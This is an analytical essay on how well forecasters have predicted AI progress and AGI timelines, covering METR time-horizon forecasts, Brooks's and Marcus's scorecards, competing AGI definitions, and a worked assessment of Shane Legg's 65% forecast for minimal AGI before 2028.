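Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster who now works at METR, made a forecast that went out of date in weeks. On 14 January 2026, she predicted the length of the longest software tasks that AI would complete half the time by the end of the year. METR measures a task's length by how long a person needs to do it. Her median was 24 hours, with a 60% chance of a result between 15 and 40. The best system at the time managed about five hours, and the trend since 2019 pointed to a little under 20 by the end of the year, so her median already allowed for some acceleration.

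Claude Opus 4.6 reached a time horizon of about 12 hours in February. By March, Cotra had decided that her forecast was much too low and raised it to over 100 hours (*Revisiting a prediction ten months early*, Planned Obsolescence, 2026). METR's set had 19 software tasks that would take a person more than eight hours, and Claude Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least once and four reliably.

Part of Cotra's reasoning was that a month-long project, unlike the debugging of a single failing test, can usefully be split among several people. She compares big projects to a school test with a hundred questions, which is really a hundred tasks of thirty seconds each. If AI agents could reliably do 80-hour pieces, and other agents could hand them out, a project's total length would matter much less. She doubts that this will work fully, because dividing a six-month project cleanly enough might itself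 take two months.

Cotra's first forecast was probably too low, but her second isn't necessarily right. Going from 5 to 12 hours in two and a half months means doubling every two months, and the 12-hour estimate was very imprecise. METR's tasks also can't show whether any system has reached 100 hours, a problem Cotra had foreseen. She also gave a 10% chance that AI would take over all AI research, with no need for humans, by the end of 2026. That now looks very unlikely, but events given a 10% chance should fail to happen nine times out of ten.

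Others made the same mistake in the spring. In a survey that opened on 20 April, the median expert predicted that the longest tasks AI would complete 80% of the time would reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year, up from 1.5. Before the survey closed, METR reported 3.1 hours for Claude Mythos Preview.

Forecasts have instead overestimated what AI can do in real work. *AI 2027*, a scenario published in 2025, had AI completing tasks of several months by now. Naam calculates that this is more than 100 times as long as the tasks AI agents complete 80% of the time inside OpenAI, and puts the length at Google at only nine minutes. *AI 2027* based its numbers on METR-style tasks and warned that AI's performance on real work might lag well behind. A forecaster could therefore have underestimated AI's benchmark results in 2026 while greatly overestimating its ability to do the work the benchmark is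 supposed to represent.

### Keeping score as a sceptic

On 1 January 2018, Rodney Brooks published dated predictions about self-driving cars, AI and space travel, and he has graded them every year since. Most give a "no earlier than" year, and some also give a year by which the event will happen. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* (Brooks, 2026), he concludes that they held up pretty well but were a little too optimistic overall.

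His proudest success is a 2018 prediction that the next big thing in AI "beyond deep learning" would emerge between 2023 and 2027, and that researchers had already published papers about it. He counts ChatGPT and similar language models as that thing, and the key paper had appeared in 2017. He admits that he had no idea it would be language models and that he was lucky with the date. Counting the prediction as a success still seems generous, because language models are a form of deep learning and he had predicted something beyond it.

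He gives himself lower marks on other predictions. He expected a conversational agent with long-term memory to be in use by 2025 and, from that year on, a laboratory robot that could carry a parcel from a van into a house. He thinks neither has appeared. He also failed to foresee how quickly SpaceX's Falcon 9 launches would increase. Their total went from 46 to 582 in eight years, which he puts at 38% growth a year.

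A prediction that something will happen "no earlier than" a certain year is easy to get right if the event may never happen. Brooks predicted that private companies would fly tourists to the edge of space more than once a week by 2026 but no earlier than 2022. They still don't, so he was wrong about 2026, but his prediction would have counted as correct if he had said only "no earlier than 2022."

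*House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions* (Brooks, 2026) settles seven predictions for 2026 to 2028 ahead of time. One was that driverless taxis would not serve 50 of the 100 biggest American cities before 2028. Brooks had meant cars with no human help, but he now counts services like Waymo's, in which remote staff can step in. That makes his prediction easier to refute, but he still expects it to hold because Waymo would have to expand from about ten cities to fifty in 2027. Companies, rather than Brooks, changed the meaning of "flying car," which they now use for electric helicopters that can't drive on a road.

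Gary Marcus, another critic of the industry, counts 16 of his 17 confident predictions for 2025 as correct, including that AGI would not arrive. Predicting that rare events won't happen tends to produce a good tally. If an event has a 10% chance of happening each year, a prediction of "not this year" has a 90% chance of being right, yet the event has a 65% chance of happening within ten years.

Scoring probabilities is fairer. The Brier score, a common method, takes the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, counting 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Suppose the event comes in the tenth year. A sceptic who said 0% every year has a total penalty of 1. Someone who correctly said 10% every year has

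9 × 0.1² + 0.9² = 0.90

which is hardly better. Ten years of forecasts about a single rare event can't show which of the two understood it.

### One word for several events

In September, Jensen Huang of Nvidia responded to the release of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra by saying that AGI had arrived (Revell, 2026, *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'*). OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said the world was entering the AGI era, whether one dated it from this model, the last one or the next. Marcus objected that Huang had offered no definition (Business Today, 2026, *Nvidia's Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'*). Astra met one or two of the ten points in Marcus's own definition.

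Other speakers define what they are predicting. Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, distinguishes "minimal AGI", which can do the cognitive tasks that most people can, from "full AGI", which can also match exceptional achievements such as new scientific theories and symphonies. On 25 November 2026 he put the chance of minimal AGI before 2028 at over 50%, and provisionally at 65%, according to Digg's *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot*.

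His co-founder Demis Hassabis sets a higher bar. In January 2026, he required all human cognitive abilities, including Einstein's and Mozart's, as well as physical skill (quoted in Marcus (2026), *Sir Demis Hassabis vs Sir Demis Hassabis*). He later proposed an "Einstein Test", in which an AI system that knows only what people knew in 1911 would have to come up with general relativity (Kanchwala (2026), *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years*).

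The outside panel answered a much more specific question. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines AGI as a system that outperforms professionals at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks they do. The system must also be on sale and cost no more than five times as much to run as human labour.

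| Forecaster | What has to happen | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Huang | not defined | already here |
| Legg | AI does the cognitive tasks most people can do | 65% before 2028 |
| Hassabis | AI has the full range of human cognition | 2028 or 2029 |
| Panel, superforecasters | AI beats top professionals in all desk jobs, at limited cost | median 2047 |
| Panel, experts | the same | median 2050 |

Legg's 65% implies a median no later than 2027, at least 20 years before the superforecasters' median and 23 before the experts'. A stricter definition might add three to six years to his date, since he expects full AGI that long after minimal AGI, according to The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI"*. Full AGI is in some ways harder than the panel's milestone, which doesn't require matching Einstein.

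The panel's limit on cost might add about two more years, if the first such system cost 50 times as much as human labour and its cost fell by two thirds each year. The panel's date is also the year when more than half of its members will agree that AGI exists. An expert who expects AGI in 2040, and expects colleagues to take three years to accept it, should answer 2043. Six years for the definition, two for cost and three for agreement would explain about half the gap, and the rest is a real disagreement about the speed of progress.

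That disagreement also appears when everyone uses the same measure. The median expert on the panel expected AI to complete eight-hour software tasks 80% of the time by 2030, and the median superforecaster by 2028. Mythos Preview was at 3.1 hours on that measure in May 2026. Eight hours is 1.4 doublings further on, so AI would get there in early 2027 if it kept to METR's original trend of doubling every seven months. The experts evidently expect the trend to slow.

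In 2024 Legg said AGI might come within a few years but that practical deployment was "decades away", because costs had to fall and robotics had to mature (ITPro Today's *DeepMind Co-founder* (2024)). If he still believes this, his view and the panel's may be closer than their dates are. But the panel's question excludes physical work, and AI has advanced a great deal since he said this.

News reports often leave out a condition in the panel's forecast. The median of 2050 applies only if a majority of the panel agrees before 2100 that AGI exists. The median expert gave that an 80% chance. Multiplying this by the 50% chance implied by the median date gives about a 40% chance by 2050, and the chance reaches 50% only in the late 2050s. The experts still allowed for earlier dates, since the same calculation gives a 20% chance by 2039. According to comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's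 *Introducing LEAP*, the institute had earlier revised a report after readers criticised a survey question that asked people to predict a panel's judgement.

### Dates that move

In December 2025 Hassabis said AGI was five to ten years away. By May 2026 he was saying around 2030, and later that year he said two to three years, according to Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* (2026). In less than a year, the middle of his range moved more than four years earlier, from mid-2033 to early 2029. The old habit of always saying twenty years had the opposite effect, moving the predicted date later as time passed.

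One reason he gives is progress with AI agents. But he has also acknowledged using some urgent language to make governments and economists take AI more seriously. His definition also included physical skill in January, and it may no longer do so. A change of date is good evidence of faster progress only if the definition and the speaker's purpose stay the same.

Other forecasters have moved back and forth. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines 2023-2026* (2026) finds that people generally brought their dates forward in 2023 and 2024 and pushed them back in 2025. Everyone who changed their forecast between January and April 2026 brought it forward. Two reversals in four years suggest that people are reacting to whichever models came out most recently. A long run of changes in one direction suggests instead that they are reacting too slowly, because someone who expects to change their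 mind in a particular direction should do so at once.

Legg has hardly changed his date. In a blog post at the end of 2011, he first gave human-level AI a 50% chance of arriving by 2028 (IT之家's *谷歌 DeepMind 联合创始人：到 2028 年人类有 50% 的可能实现 AGI*). The date was then 17 years away, within the range that Armstrong and Sotala distrusted. He repeated the prediction in 2023 and 2024, and told the Financial Times in September 2026 that he was still "comfortable" with it (CNA's *DeepMind co-founder warns AI capabilities must not outrun safety controls, FT reports*).

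Keeping the same figure as a deadline approaches amounts to becoming more optimistic. Suppose someone in 2011 had spread the 50% evenly over the 17 years from 2012 to 2028, about 2.9% a year. By the end of 2026, fifteen of those years have passed without AGI. If nothing else had changed, the chance of AGI in the remaining two years would be

2 × 2.9% / (1 − 15 × 2.9%) ≈ 10%

To stay at 50%, this forecaster must have seen evidence that raised the odds more than eightfold. Legg probably gave the later years more weight from the start, which makes the required change smaller. Deep learning, language models and reasoning models all arrived in those years, so a large change in the odds isn't unreasonable.

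### Expecting a trend to last as long as it has

A reader who doesn't trust any of these people might use Scott Alexander's default, which is to expect a trend that nobody understands to last about as long again as it already has. He illustrates it with a geyser in *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* (May 2026). An eruption in the next hour is extremely unlikely if the geyser last erupted 100,000 years ago, but quite likely if it last erupted ten minutes ago.

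The formula behind this default follows from one assumption. Let f be the share of its total life that the trend has completed when someone looks at it, and assume that every value of f between 0 and 1 is equally likely. A trend that is T years old will have a total life of T/f. It lasts at least t more years if T/f is at least T + t, which means that f is at most T/(T + t). Since all values of f are equally likely, that is also the probability:

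chance of lasting at least t more years = T / (T + t)

Alexander dates the current era of AI from 2019, which made it seven years old. The chance that it lasts at least two more years is 7/9, or 78%, and the chance that it ends sooner is

1 − 7/9 = 2/9 ≈ 22%

He admits that the starting date is fairly arbitrary, and the result depends heavily on it.

| Start of the trend | Age in May 2026 | Chance that it ends within two years |
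|---|---|---|
| AlexNet, 2012 | 14 years | 13% |
| Alexander's earlier date, 2017 | 9 years | 18% |
| Alexander's main date, 2019 | 7 years | 22% |
| Reasoning models, 2024 | about 2 years | 50% |
| Faster progress at Anthropic, October 2025 | 7 months | 77% |

Alexander counts from the last time the trend changed shape. METR later found a faster pace at Anthropic, which would justify using the last row, at least for that company. The 22% covers any change of shape by 2028, including an acceleration if AI starts improving itself, so the chance of a slowdown alone is lower.

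He also writes that the trend should last another seven years "on average", but seven years is the median. The formula gives so much weight to extremely long lifetimes that the average is infinite, which shows how little information about the physical world the formula contains.

A forecast based only on a trend's age can be badly wrong. By 1958 the world's population had grown along von Foerster's curve for almost 2,000 years, so the rule would have put the chance of a change within ten years at about 0.5%. Yet the growth rate peaked and began to fall in the 1960s. Demographers who looked at birth rates and family size had a better chance of seeing this coming than anyone who knew only the trend's age. But demographers can also predict changes that don't come. Alexander points out that in countries with falling birth rates, the United Nations has repeatedly predicted that the decline was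 about to level off, but it continued.

Alexander mainly uses the rule to shift the burden of proof. Someone who says AI will never reach some alarming level should either present a model of what will stop it or explain why the default doesn't apply. This is fair, but the burden applies equally to someone who says AI will reach that level by 2028. Even if the trend lasts, the forecaster has to show that it leads to that level by then.

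### Testing Legg's forecast with five questions

Legg's 65% forecast is a good one to examine because he gives a probability, a deadline and a definition. Five questions help to judge it: what quantity does it predict, what drives that quantity, what could limit it, why would the predicted level be a breakthrough, and how wrong have similar forecasts been?

No published number tracks progress towards minimal AGI. Legg proposes a test in which an AI system must first pass a full set of typical human cognitive tasks. Teams of people with complete access to the system must then search for months without finding a weakness. If the search took six months, a system would have to exist by mid-2027 to pass before 2028. METR's time horizon covers mostly software tasks, so it can't substitute for this test.

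*A Definition of AGI* comes closer. It compares AI with a well-educated adult in ten areas of cognition, and scores GPT-4 at 27% and GPT-5, released 29 months later, at 57%. A straight line through the two scores reaches 100% in early 2029, about a year after Legg's deadline, but two points are too few to establish a trend. The average also hides the main difficulty. If the ten areas count equally, a system that is perfect in nine and has no lasting memory scores 90% but would still fail Legg's test.

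Legg gave his 65% forecast in November 2026, the month that AI helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis. Hardly any human could have done that, but the month's mathematical results support his forecast less than they seem to, because minimal AGI depends on a system's weakest ability, not its strongest.

The trends driving AI progress seem fairly likely to continue until the deadline. Data centres take years to build, so most of the computing power for 2027 must already exist or be under construction. OpenAI projects that its research computing will keep growing at roughly the old rate until about 2028. AI agents are also taking over more of the research. The companies could change this by deliberately slowing down, but the deadline is only thirteen months after the forecast.

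What could limit progress is harder to judge. In April Hassabis listed continuous learning, memory and reliable reasoning as unsolved problems. Today's models don't automatically update what they know after a new experience, whereas almost any office worker can remember a colleague's explanation a month later. If larger models and better engineering can fix this, the remaining work is what Armstrong and Sotala call grind, and thirteen months might be enough. If it takes a new idea, the computing budget and METR's trend are little help in predicting the date.

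Whether minimal AGI would count as a breakthrough depends on who is judging. A system that could learn any ordinary desk job would matter enormously to employers if it were cheap enough, but Legg's milestone, unlike the panel's, doesn't include a price. For a mathematician, the breakthrough has already happened, with systems that Legg doesn't consider AGI. The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, uses a more practical milestone, based on a choice a company might really face. Its *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) defines an "Automated Coder" as an AI so useful that the leading company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.

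Similar forecasts have been wrong in both directions. Simon was decades too early about machines doing all human work, and AI Impacts expects people who work on AGI to name dates that are too early. But the superforecasters of 2022 gave very low odds to things that happened within three years. Experience with other technologies gives a rough minimum for the error. In Farmer and Lafond's model, for a technology that improves by about 40% a year and has seven years of data, a level that the trend puts one year away typically arrives about a year early or late. The model assumes a measurable trend, which minimal AGI doesn't have.

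An outsider has good reason to go well below 65%, because the test requires every typical ability, at least one important ability is still missing, and the search for weaknesses would use up part of the time. But a figure of 2 or 3% would repeat the mistake the superforecasters made about the mathematics olympiad. Marcus's prediction that AGI will not arrive in 2026 or 2027 does not help choose a number between these, because he shares Hassabis's stricter definition, so he and Legg could both be right.
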